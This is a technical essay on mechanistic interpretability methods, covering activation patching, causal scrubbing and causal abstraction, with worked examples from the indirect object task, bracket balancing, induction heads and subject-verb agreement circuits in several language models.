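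Wu and colleagues' calculation uses the remaining part at its reduced length. If we first rescale it to length 1, as the formula for patching along a direction requires, the output is exactly 5 and the third unit passes. But then the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes, because only one line in this space affects the output and both directions have the same remaining part. So they are right that the test does not separate the two directions in the toy network, though not quite for the reason they give. This result doesn't apply directly to GPT-2 small, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

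They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small weak. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, while their own DAS studies had reached about 85% on another task. They take 4.2% to mean that the search found no relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that this standard is too strict for a single component, because several components usually contribute to an answer. Three components that each removed half of the logit difference would together reverse the answer.

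Both sides expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common, and both accept that the toy network has more than one valid description. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer gives the supposedly illusory direction the role of the third unit. Wu and colleagues say the geometry deserves careful study. The two sides disagree about what a successful patch along such a direction reveals. Wu and colleagues would take it to reveal a fact about the network's latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that almost every MLP between two communicating heads would contain a real representation of what the heads communicate.

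Patching the whole MLP seems to be the better guide to what it passes on. This gives the MLP an activation that the model produces on the order-swapped prompt, and it does not push the answer towards the other name. A patch along one direction can create an activation that no prompt produces, such as (3, 2, 1) in the toy network, where the second unit is otherwise always zero. Such a patch shows that the later layers would respond to that activation if it occurred. The whole-MLP patch could miss two directions with opposite effects that cancel and leave the output unchanged. Even then, what the MLP passes on in total would do little to choose between Mary and John.

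## Testing a full explanation by the swaps it permits

A swap at one component tests what that component passes on, but an explanation of a circuit covers many components. It matches each of them with a variable, such as the slot of the repeated name, and treats the rest of the model as irrelevant. The explanation therefore implies many swaps that should not reduce the model's performance. If a head encodes only the slot of the repeated name, its activation can be replaced with its activation from any other prompt with the same slot, while an irrelevant component's activation can come from any prompt at all. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes how to make as many of these swaps as possible in a single run and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

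### The algorithm

A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a smaller graph of variables that people can understand, and a mapping from each node of the smaller graph to a node of the model's graph. Researchers can redraw the model's graph in any way that keeps the output the same on every prompt in the dataset. For example, they can split a head's output into two parts that add up to it. For each variable, they have to say only which prompts should be interchangeable at the matching node, not how the activation encodes the variable.

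The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference prompt from the dataset and keep its correct answer for scoring.
2. At the output node, look at each input that matters according to the hypothesis. For each one, draw a new prompt that agrees with the current prompt on that input's variable.
3. Draw one random prompt and use it for all the node's other inputs.
4. Go back to each input from step 2 and treat it the same way, with its newly drawn prompt as the current one, until you reach the tokens.
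5. Compute forwards from all the drawn prompts and score the result against the reference prompt's answer.

If a head feeds two later heads, the method makes a separate draw for each. The number of paths through a transformer grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues consider the method intractable in many cases and left it out of their experiments.

The score compares the average loss after scrubbing with the model's normal loss and with a baseline:

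$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

The baseline is usually the loss when the model's outputs are shuffled among the prompts. The score can be negative or exceed 100%.

The *Causal scrubbing* appendix explains why the method resamples activations instead of averaging them. Suppose a model normally uses components 1 and 2, but component 3 replaces component 2 whenever component 2 outputs zero. If component 2's average output is also zero, setting it to that average does not change performance, so component 2 looks irrelevant. Resampling its output from another prompt does not activate component 3, so performance drops.

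### An example by hand

In this example, the whole dataset is the four standard prompts of the indirect object task. The hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only which slot holds the repeated name, the name movers output the name in the other slot, and the rest of the model is irrelevant. The reference prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and its answer is "Mary".

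1. The name movers' output encodes the answer, so we need a prompt whose answer is "Mary". We draw the order swap, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".
2. The name movers need the names in the two slots, which are now John and Mary. We draw the renamed prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which has the same names in the same slots.
3. They also need the slot of the repeated name, which is now the first. We draw the subject swap, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which agrees on this.
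4. Everything else comes from a random prompt.

The name movers now have John in the first slot, Mary in the second and a signal to avoid the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", although no part of it has processed the reference prompt.

But the S-inhibition heads also send the token signal, which is "avoid Mary" on the subject-swapped prompt. The same conflict arose when Wang and colleagues gave these heads a renamed prompt, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77. Half of the draws in step 3 produce this conflict and half don't, so we should expect an average of about 2.66. The same arithmetic works for other hypotheses about these heads:

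| Variable the heads are supposed to encode | Prompts they may receive | Expected logit difference | Share of 3.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | all four | 0.29 | 8% |
| Repeated name | original, order swap | 1.28 | 36% |
| Slot of the repeated name | original, renaming | 2.66 | 75% |
| Both | original | 3.55 | 100% |

These are estimates, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments the rest of the model received the original prompt. The 100% in the last row is also uninformative, because no two of the four prompts agree on both signals, so there is nothing to swap. A larger dataset would allow such swaps, but it would also change the row above. With 100 possible names, a prompt that agrees on the slot will usually have two names that aren't in the original, so the token signal will refer to someone the original doesn't mention. The measured logit difference in that case was 2.45,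 or 69%.

Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later applied causal scrubbing to the published circuit. He gave the circuit the correct prompt and gave the paths outside it the same template with random names. In the first experiment he left all the MLPs alone, since the discoverers had made no claims about them. A co-author of *Causal Scrubbing* has since called that team's results on this task mediocre.

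### Balanced brackets

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and none closes before it opens. The string "())(" meets the first condition but not the second. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the numbers are equal and that the string starts with an opening bracket, while a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.

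The first version of the hypothesis left out the check on the opening bracket and recovered 88% of the loss. Adding the check raised the score to 93%. The researchers then made the hypothesis more specific by describing how the heads get their information. The score was 88% with details about the two counting heads, 84% with details about the depth head, and 72% with both.

More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so small mistakes have more chances to distort the result. The final version combined up to 51 strings in a single run, 42 of them for the depth head, which got a separate string for each position. A false sign of imbalance at one position can be enough to make this head treat the whole string as unbalanced. The part of the hypothesis about this head recovered only 77% at first. It recovered 84% after the researchers allowed for an earlier head that attended a little to earlier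 brackets, when it should have attended only to the current and later ones.

The percentages are easy to overrate. The scale runs from 0% at a loss of 4.30, the result of shuffling the model's confident outputs, to 100% at the intact model's loss of 0.0003. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57 and score 87%. The final hypothesis had a higher loss, 1.22. According to the appendix, the shuffled baseline is appropriate because the aim is to explain the model's particular guesses, but the percentage means little as a fraction.

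### Induction

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studies a two-layer language model without MLPs. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later ends in "Mrs. Durs". In the standard account, a previous-token head records at the earlier "ley" that the token before it was "urs". An induction head at the second "urs" uses this record to find "ley" and copy it.

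If this explanation is right, the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token embeddings, and their keys depend only on the previous-token head. The researchers tested this by taking all other inputs to the queries, keys and values from another text. Replacing the induction heads' entire output raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the researchers scored each hypothesis by the share of this increase it avoided. The share was 90% when they swapped only the other inputs to the values, 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries. It was 35% when they did all three together.

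Query and key had the lowest scores, so most of the later changes concerned them:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to the current or previous token | 62% |
| Query and key depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| As above, but the previous-token head and three heads that attend to repeats of the current token run normally for query and key | 91% |
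| As in the 76% version, but in the query the three repeat heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The three repeat heads were hard to approximate by their average attention, because the repeated tokens are in different places in every text. But attending to a copy of a token in the first layer gives the same output as attending to the token itself, so the last version works. The researchers wanted this version despite its lower score because it is more informative about what the heads do.

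All these hypotheses specify which paths carry relevant information, but not which variable each path carries, so the only inputs swapped were those supposed to be irrelevant. A score of 86% supports the choice of paths more than it supports a complete account of induction.

A few months later, a *Causal Scrubbing* co-author wrote that they didn't really know what such percentages meant. They suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs on which the model fails. The team later gave up interpretability research, partly because of these results. However, another researcher reported that an explanation of modular arithmetic in a toy model held up quite well.

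### Swaps between prompts that disagree

Causal scrubbing exchanges activations between prompts that agree on a variable, and expects no change. An interchange intervention can also use prompts that disagree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat an explanation as a simple causal model $H$ whose variables correspond to parts of the network. If component $C$ encodes variable $V$, then making the same swap in both should give the same answer:

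$$M(x;\, C \leftarrow x') = H(x;\, V \leftarrow x')$$

The right-hand side is $H$'s output on $x$ when $V$ is set to its value on $x'$. If $V$ has the same value on both prompts, this is $H(x)$, and the swap should change nothing. If the values differ, $H$ predicts a particular output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two sides match.

Causal scrubbing gives the same score to two hypotheses about the indirect object task that disagree about what the name movers do. In both, the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name and its position. The name movers use only the name to decide what to avoid under the first hypothesis, and only the position under the second. Both rules give the right answer on every standard prompt. The hypotheses also match the heads with the same variables, so causal scrubbing makes the same swaps for both.

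Swaps between prompts that disagree can distinguish the two rules. The first rule predicts "Mary" when the heads receive the order-swapped prompt and "John" when they receive the renamed one, and the second rule predicts the reverse. Wang and colleagues' results match the second rule in both cases.

Causal scrubbing would have caught the first rule, with an expected score of 36%, if the hypothesis had been that these heads pass on only the repeated name. But the researcher can also include the slot, and this extra variable rules out the swaps that would reveal the hypothesis's flaw.

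The second rule predicts the preferred name after all three swaps, even though the name movers also use the token signal. Measuring accuracy only by the preferred name doesn't reveal their use of that signal, but scrubbing a slot-only hypothesis does, with a loss of 25% or more. A simple interchange intervention leaves the rest of the model on the original prompt, so it doesn't test whether the rest is irrelevant. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) found that each method they compared accepts some hypotheses that others reject (*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*).

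When a reader suggested adding swaps that should change the answer, one of the *Causal Scrubbing* authors replied that such swaps could push the model too far from its normal activations. An explanation could then fail even though it was correct for ordinary prompts. The concern is fair here because the two signals never point to different names in ordinary prompts. But the swaps permitted by the slot-only hypothesis create the same conflict, so leaving out swaps that should change the answer doesn't guarantee normal activations.

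Both methods also need someone to propose the correspondence. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong correspondence can miss real causal structure.

### False explanations that score well

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested causal scrubbing on artificial graphs with known explanations. The method identified true hypotheses and measured how wrong others were, but it also had limitations.

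A hypothesis can pass the test by being too unspecific. If it holds that every component may need the entire prompt, no two different prompts are interchangeable, so there are no swaps to make and the score is 100%. A high score therefore means little unless the hypothesis permits many swaps. The appendix has only a tentative proposal for rewarding specific hypotheses, which is to limit how much they can restrict the choice of prompts.

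Errors can also cancel. If a hypothesis leaves out the negative name movers, their activations come from random prompts and no longer oppose the right answer as consistently. This improves the score and can hide the damage from another missing component. Separate draws can also improve the score by reducing noise. For example, the sum of two noise terms that each have a variance of 1 has a variance of 4 if the terms are always equal, but only 2 if they come from two different prompts.

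The appendix also describes a game in which swaps give a model knowledge it doesn't have. The model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code it can't compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and gets 0.

One false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy rounds and the correct bit in hard ones. If the reference is a hard round whose correct bit is 1, the permitted replacements are hard rounds with the same correct bit and easy rounds in which the model guesses 1. Half of the draws are easy rounds, and these give the right answer. The model's average in hard rounds therefore rises from 0 to 5 points, and its overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6.

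One remedy is to let an opponent add details to the hypothesis and allow a swap only if both the original and the expanded hypothesis permit it. In the game, the opponent would add the type of round, which would block swaps between easy and hard rounds and eliminate the gain. The method has no general solution when the two sides draw the model's graph in incompatible ways.

Comparing the model's outputs before and after scrubbing, instead of its average loss, would catch some but not all of these cases. For example, if three components contribute $s$, $s$ and $-s$, their sum is $s$, so a hypothesis that includes only the first reproduces the output exactly.

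The dataset also limits what the test can distinguish. If it contains only BABA prompts, the second name is always the one that isn't repeated, so no permitted swap can show which of the two variables a head encodes. If two variables are correlated but don't always match, an explanation that uses the wrong one will still score fairly well. The method also requires exact agreement, so it can't swap prompts whose values of a continuous variable are only nearly equal.

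Some explanations can't be told apart even with every possible two-name prompt. With only two names, the slot to avoid determines the slot to choose, so "avoid John's slot" and "choose Mary's slot" permit the same swaps. Swaps between prompts where these slots differ don't help, because both explanations predict the same new answer. Telling them apart would require prompts with a third name, where avoiding one slot leaves two to choose from.

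### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the models themselves easier to explain. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar pretraining loss.

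One circuit determines whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in an early MLP detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections and 12 nodes, each smaller than a whole head.

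Gao and colleagues validated their circuits by mean ablation, a weaker test than causal scrubbing. They fixed every node outside a circuit at its average over the pretraining data, and the model could still do the task. This average preserves less information about the task than an average over task prompts would. When they instead ablated only the nodes in the circuit, the model performed much worse.

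Mean ablation leaves activations inside the circuit as they were, so it tests which nodes the task needs, not what they encode. To scrub the explanation of the quotation-mark circuit, one would replace the second neuron's activations with those from other prompts that have the same kind of mark, while making all the other permitted swaps. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits for three tasks by hand and checked their descriptions of individual nodes with patching experiments, but they did not test all the descriptions together.

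They also used one explanation to find inputs on which the model fails. The circuit for closing nested lists estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all preceding tokens. The average shrinks as a list gets longer, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. The full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, and so did dense models of similar ability.

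## Singular and plural swaps in subject-verb agreement

In the indirect object task, the answer is always one of the names in the prompt, so a model can produce it by copying. Copying doesn't work for subject-verb agreement. After "The guard near the doctors", the verb must be "is" rather than "are", and neither word is in the prompt. The model has to determine whether the subject is singular or plural, and it must have learned which verb form goes with each.

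In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) built such prompts from 16 subject nouns, six prepositions and a second noun, called the distractor, between the subject and the verb. The table shows how changing one part of the prompt affects the right answer.

| Change | Prompt | Verb | Number of the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | is | plural |
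| Subject's number | The guards near the doctors | are | plural |
| Distractor's number | The guard near the doctor | is | singular |
| Preposition | The guard behind the doctors | is | plural |
| Choice of noun | The pilot near the doctors | is | plural |

The verb form is equivariant to changes in the subject's number, because it switches between singular and plural along with the subject, and invariant to the other changes. Together, these symmetries point to one variable, subject number, because prompts with the same subject number take the same verb form, whatever else differs between them.

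### Shortcuts that the swaps exclude

A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would predict "are" after "The guard near the doctors". It would be right on only two of the four prompts that combine "guard" or "guards" with "doctor" or "doctors", the two where both nouns have the same number. Crossing two changes this way is standard practice. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) did so in most of their tests in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, to factor out the frequency of single words and short word sequences.

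A rule that matches the verb to the first noun in the sentence also passes every test in the table. Yao and colleagues' prompts that open with a phrase such as "At the office" can exclude this rule. All six opening phrases contain a singular noun, so the rule would always choose a singular verb and be wrong for every plural subject. Yao and colleagues measured the agreement gap, which is the log probability of the right verb minus that of the verb with the other number. The first-noun rule would give an average gap near zero on these prompts. For pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, the average was 4.33 with the opening phrase and 3.48 without it.

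Memorized noun-verb pairs are harder to rule out. A model with no general notion of number could learn from its training text that "guard" goes with "is" and "guards" with "are", and it would pass every test that uses familiar nouns. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, therefore taught two new words, "wug" and "wugs", to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images as well as text. They trained only the vectors for these words. The training pictures showed either one invented creature or several, and the captions were otherwise identical, so the model could learn which word was plural only from the pictures. It could not use the final "s" as a clue, because each word was a single new token whose spelling the model never saw.

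They then tested the new words in 2,800 pairs of sentences, with up to three distractors of the opposite number. Both versions preferred the right verb more often than chance, although accuracy was lower than with real nouns and fell with more distractors. Memorized noun-verb pairs can't explain this, since neither new word had appeared in any text with a singular or plural verb. The models may still rely on such pairs for common nouns, which could partly explain their higher accuracy on those nouns.

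Even with familiar nouns, the invariances hold only approximately in models. At the end of training, pythia-1b chose the right verb for both members of a singular-plural pair in 94.8% of cases, and its errors involved distractors of the opposite number. Psycholinguists call this effect agreement attraction, and people show it too. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that models do worse on some complex structures than on others, which may mean they use more specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general rule. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) criticizes earlier comparisons with human readers for testing only distractors inside prepositional phrases, and only configurations in which attraction occurs. A model that matches people on these sentences could still differ from them on others.

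### A direction for subject number

A model that always chose the right verb would have to compute something equivalent to subject number, but it could spread that information over many components. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, looked for this information in Google's Gemma 2B by patching activations between prompts that differed only in the subject's number. In early layers, patching at the subject noun changed the verb. At layer 13, the information reached the last token, mainly through one attention head.

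This head's outputs for singular and plural subjects separated along the direction in which they varied most. Later components read this direction. One neuron in the same layer's MLP raised the scores of "are" and "were" when its activation was positive, and those of "is", "was" and "has" when it was negative.

The same head affected the verb in Spanish prompts. To test whether the two languages share the variable, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction $v$ from English prompts and used it to change the head's output $h$ on Spanish ones:

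$$h' = h \pm \alpha v$$

Adding the direction switched the model's preference from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it did the reverse. In one example, "son" and "eran" ("are" and "were") replaced "es" and "era" ("is" and "was") among the ten most likely next words, while most of the other words stayed the same.

Unlike in patching, the experimenters chose the size of the change, $\alpha$. They did so using separate validation prompts, but a large $\alpha$ could still push the head beyond its normal range. The Spanish result shows that later layers treat the English direction as a signal for number, while the evidence that the head normally supplies this signal comes from the patching.

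Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in two other Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction completely reversed the Spanish preference for plural subjects but only weakened it for singular subjects. Part of the mechanism also seems to depend on the language, since a neuron in layer 17 of the original model was active only for plural subjects and promoted plural verbs in several languages other than English. English and Spanish are fairly closely related, and all three models belong to one family.

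*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) extended the search to six models from four families, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-32B. In each model, one direction in the residual stream at the last token controlled agreement. Removing it made agreement worse, and reversing it made the models use the opposite grammatical number throughout longer generated passages.

Some of this would happen in any model. Schiffman measured agreement as the logits of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was". After the last layer, apart from a final normalization, this difference is the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed vector, so some direction there always controls the verb, however the model found the subject. A direction in an earlier layer is more informative, especially if it follows the subject's number when the distractor's number is different.

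### The same swap in 29 languages

Replacing "I" with "he" changes the Spanish verb from "hablo" to "habla", but the Swedish verb is "talar" in both cases. The verb is therefore equivariant under this swap in Spanish and invariant in Swedish. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to study when multilingual models use the same attention heads for different languages.

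The study compared 29 languages, using six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each prompt was a short exercise in the language being tested, such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". The prompt pairs contrasted "I" with "you", "I" with "he", "we" with "they", and "he" with "they". In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the subject in these contrasts. In English it changes in only some of them, and in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian Bokmål and Swedish it does not change.

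In the languages where the verb changes, Gidi and colleagues kept a verb only if its two forms differed in just the last token. For example, they kept "meto" and "metes", which split into "met" + "o" and "met" + "es", but not "conozco" and "conoces", which split into "con" + "oz" + "co" and "con" + "oces". They also removed prompts for which the model did not produce the right form, and included a language in a model's results only if at least 50 prompts remained.

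They measured sharing in three steps:

1. Patch one head's output from the prompt with the desired verb form into the prompt with the other form.
2. Calculate how much of the preference for the desired form returns:

$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{other}}}{\Delta_{\text{desired}} - \Delta_{\text{other}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit difference in favor of the desired form.

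3. Do this for every head, take the absolute values, and correlate the resulting list with the list for another language in the same model.

The correlation between languages in which the verb changes averaged 0.59. It was highest, at 0.69, for changes from "I" to "you" and lowest, at 0.50, for changes from "they" to "we". It varied a lot between pairs of languages, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Because the lists contain absolute values, a head that promotes the right form in one language and suppresses it in another still counts as shared.

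The formula doesn't work for Swedish, which has only one form, so the denominator would be zero. For comparisons with the four control languages, the researchers instead measured how much the patch raised the logit of the correct form. On this measure, languages with agreement were much more similar to one another than to the four without it. In all six models, English was closer to the languages with agreement when the contrast involved "he", the case where an English verb changes form.

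The control languages make it less likely that the shared heads only respond to a new pronoun or to the word "conjugation", since the Swedish prompts have both. But in Swedish, the right form is the same before and after the swap, so a patch has little to restore, and the scores may be mostly noise. Noisy scores correlate weakly even if the languages use the same heads. Correlating the scores from two halves of the Swedish prompts would show how much of the difference is due to noise.

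Gidi and colleagues also checked what the shared heads attend to. They divided each prompt into the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and found a similarity of about 0.93 between languages. A high score is not very surprising with only three categories, one of which receives around 69% of the attention. However, heads in languages with agreement put 29% of their attention on the pronoun, compared with 18% in the control languages.

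The study covers a narrow kind of agreement, in which the pronoun usually comes right before the verb, so the prompts can't distinguish agreement with the subject from agreement with the nearest word. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the MLPs and that the same heads may not handle ordinary sentences.

### An agreement circuit during training

Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement during the training of pythia-1b and ten runs of a smaller model, pythia-410m. Up to step 512 of 143,000, the models always preferred singular verbs. By step 2,000, pythia-1b was right on both members of a pair 99.0% of the time, slightly more often than at the end of training.

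The circuit kept changing after that. To measure a component's role, the researchers patched it from the prompt with the opposite subject number. If $G$ is the agreement gap on the original prompt, $G'$ the gap after this swap, and $G_{\text{opp}}$ the gap when the whole prompt has the opposite subject, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G'}{G - G_{\text{opp}}}$$

All three gaps use the verb that was correct for the original prompt. A score of 100% means swapping the component has the same effect as changing the subject. A second score, necessity, is the share of $G$ that mean ablation removes.

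Reaching 50% on both scores took about 555 neurons at the subject noun at step 2,000, 21 at step 18,000, and 31 at the end of training. Two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information to the last token early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. The most important head also changed in six of the ten smaller runs. A behavioral test would have missed this reorganization, because accuracy on the number swap was high from step 2,000 onwards.

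The final circuit for pythia-1b has one attention head, ten neurons at the subject and eight at the last token. Swapping its activations takes the agreement gap from 3.48 to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. Yao and colleagues selected the circuit partly by hand and don't claim it is complete. They left out the first MLP because ablating it damages the model's predictions in general, and they suggest that this MLP may build the number signal.

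These neurons handle singular and plural differently, even though the two play symmetric roles in the task. The ten neurons at the subject detect plurals. One of them has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns. Singular seems to be the circuit's default. Five of the eight later neurons reduce the preference for the correct verb, much like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, and ablating all five raises the agreement gap by about 25%.

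An explanation based on subject number also predicts which swaps will have no effect. Yao and colleagues left the circuit alone and replaced the other MLP activations in the layers and positions they had studied. The gap was 3.54 when the replacements came from prompts with the opposite subject number and 3.68 when they came from prompts with the same number. The replaced neurons therefore add little information about number, but the test didn't cover another head and some neurons at the preposition that do carry some.

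### How far the circuit generalizes

Yao and colleagues found the circuit on prompts like "The guard near the doctors" and then measured its sufficiency on others:

| Prompts | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| 13 new subject nouns | The lawyer near the doctors | 82% |
| 36 new pairs of verbs | "runs" or "run" as the answer | 85% |
| Relative clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
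| No distractor | The guard | 78% |
| Longer distractor phrase | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | The walls of the nave | 82% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The new verbs show that the circuit isn't tied to the six forms of "to be" and "to have" that the researchers used to find it. The Wikipedia sentences, from the WikiText dataset, are natural text, but nearly all start with "The", a subject noun and a prepositional phrase, like the original templates. Yao and colleagues wrote the version with the opposite number by hand, and the swap isn't always clean. For example, they changed "The method and timing of mowing is" to "The methods and timing of mowing are", although the original subject already consists of two nouns.

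The adverb "often" is more of a problem for the circuit. It doesn't affect the verb's number, and the model handles these prompts well, with an average gap of 3.70. But swapping the circuit's activations only lowers the gap to 0.56, so on average the model still prefers the original verb. The circuit's role is therefore not invariant to the added word, although the task and the model's answers are. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last token may work only directly after a noun phrase. If so, other neurons must help choose the verb after "often".

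Swaps between templates show a similar limit. If the circuit carried only subject number, the template that supplied the replacement activations shouldn't matter. Activations from prompts with a relative clause about the subject gave a sufficiency of 97% on the original templates, but those from prompts without a distractor gave only 59%. In prompts without a distractor, the subject is also the last word, so the same token has to supply the activations for both the subject position and the last position.

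### Why grammatical swaps are harder than name swaps

Wang and colleagues could swap any two of their 100 names without changing the length of the prompt. Fewer nouns and verbs can be swapped, because for token positions to line up when patching, a noun's singular and plural must have the same number of tokens, and the two verb forms should differ in only one token. This favors common words. The rule that excludes "conozco" also excludes verbs whose stem changes, and a model may be more likely to have memorized these.

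The two forms also differ in frequency. As with the preference for certain names, the average of the two agreement gaps gives the margin $m$, and half their difference gives the bias $b$, here towards singular verbs. At the end of training, pythia-1b's average gaps were 3.61 for singular subjects and 3.35 for plural ones, so $m = 3.48$ and $b = 0.13$. Early in training, the model always chose the singular, so the bias was larger than the margin, and a test of only singular subjects would have shown perfect accuracy.

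A swap can also make a sentence less natural. In the Wikipedia sentences, the average gap was 4.29 for the original wording and 3.75 for the rewritten version. Swapping two common names rarely has this effect, although it did with Lisa and Katie.

Some swaps between singular and plural subjects also change the prompt's length. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, used "Alice" for singular subjects and "Alice and Bob" for plural ones. The plural prompt is two words longer, so the last tokens are in different positions, and the model also has to combine two singular names into a plural subject. Africa's circuit for the plural prompts reached an accuracy of 0.53, close to guessing, while the full model reached 0.88. Plural agreement might depend on many components, including MLPs, or the greedy search for heads might have missed heads that only work together.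 Africa advises skepticism about conclusions from these weak results.

Most English verbs change form only in the third person singular of the present tense, which further limits the test. "I", "you", "we" and "they" all take "walk", and "walked" goes with every subject. Nouns are always in the third person, so a singular noun takes the present-tense form with "-s". A head that seems to carry subject number might therefore carry only the choice between "walks" and "walk", and swapping "guard" with "guards" doesn't show which it carries.

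Prompts with "I" could show whether a head carries the subject's number or the choice of verb form, because "I" is singular but takes "have", like a plural subject. Suppose we run the model on a prompt with "The guard" but replace the head's activation with its activation from a prompt with "I". The model should still give "has" a higher probability than "have" if the head carries number, but should switch to "have" if the head carries the choice of verb form.

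## Whether transformed prompts use the same circuit

In pythia-1b, swapping the activations of Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit has only half its usual effect when "often" comes before the verb, although the model still prefers the right verb. Perhaps the model uses a different circuit for these prompts, or perhaps the same one plus some neurons that the researchers left out. To choose between these descriptions, we need to decide what makes two circuits the same and to know how much circuits differ when only the sample of prompts changes.

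### Three senses of "the same circuit"

The most common comparison is edge overlap. Researchers find one circuit on each version of a task and divide the number of connections the two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

Researchers can also test transfer by ablating everything outside the circuit found on one version of the prompt and checking whether the circuit still does the task on the other version. Or they can patch activations between the two versions. If a component carries the same variable in the same form on both, its activation from one should work in the other.

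Comparing two circuits' edges and testing each circuit on the other's prompts can give different answers. Suppose heads A and B both send a later head C a signal for which name to avoid, and either signal is enough. A search on one set of prompts keeps the connection from A and drops the one from B as redundant, while a search on another set does the opposite. The two circuits share no edges, but each works on both sets.

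Suppose both searches keep only the connection from A, but A sends the name to avoid on some prompts and the slot to avoid on others. The circuits are then identical and transfer perfectly. We can see the difference only if we patch in A's activation from a prompt that has other names in the same slots. This changes nothing when A sends a slot, but removes the useful information when A sends a name.

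Edge overlap also depends on circuit size. If one circuit has 100 edges and another consists of 50 of them, the overlap is only 50%. We might then expect the larger circuit to transfer but not the smaller one.

### How much circuits differ between samples

Most recent comparisons use automatic searches. ACDC goes through the model's connections, resample-ablates each one, and drops it if the output barely changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. With any of these methods, a connection near the cutoff can be in the circuit on one sample and outside it on another.

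A comparison between versions of a task therefore needs a baseline. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide one for language models that grade text from 1 to 5. In one of their tasks, from the MNLI dataset, the model rates how far one sentence follows from another. They reworded the instruction, traced the circuit in Qwen2.5-7B again and kept the 200 highest-scoring edges. The overlap with the original circuit was 74.9%. Two random halves of the original data gave circuits with an overlap of only 65–70%, so the 74.9% figure is not good evidence that the wording matters much.

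The reworded prompts exceeded the split-half figure, so it is misleading for Feldhus and colleagues to call that figure a ceiling. The two halves contain different examples, and fewer of them, whereas the reworded prompts presumably reused the original examples. A fairer test would use new examples for the reworded prompts too, in samples of equal size. Still, these figures give no evidence that rewording the instruction changed the circuit.

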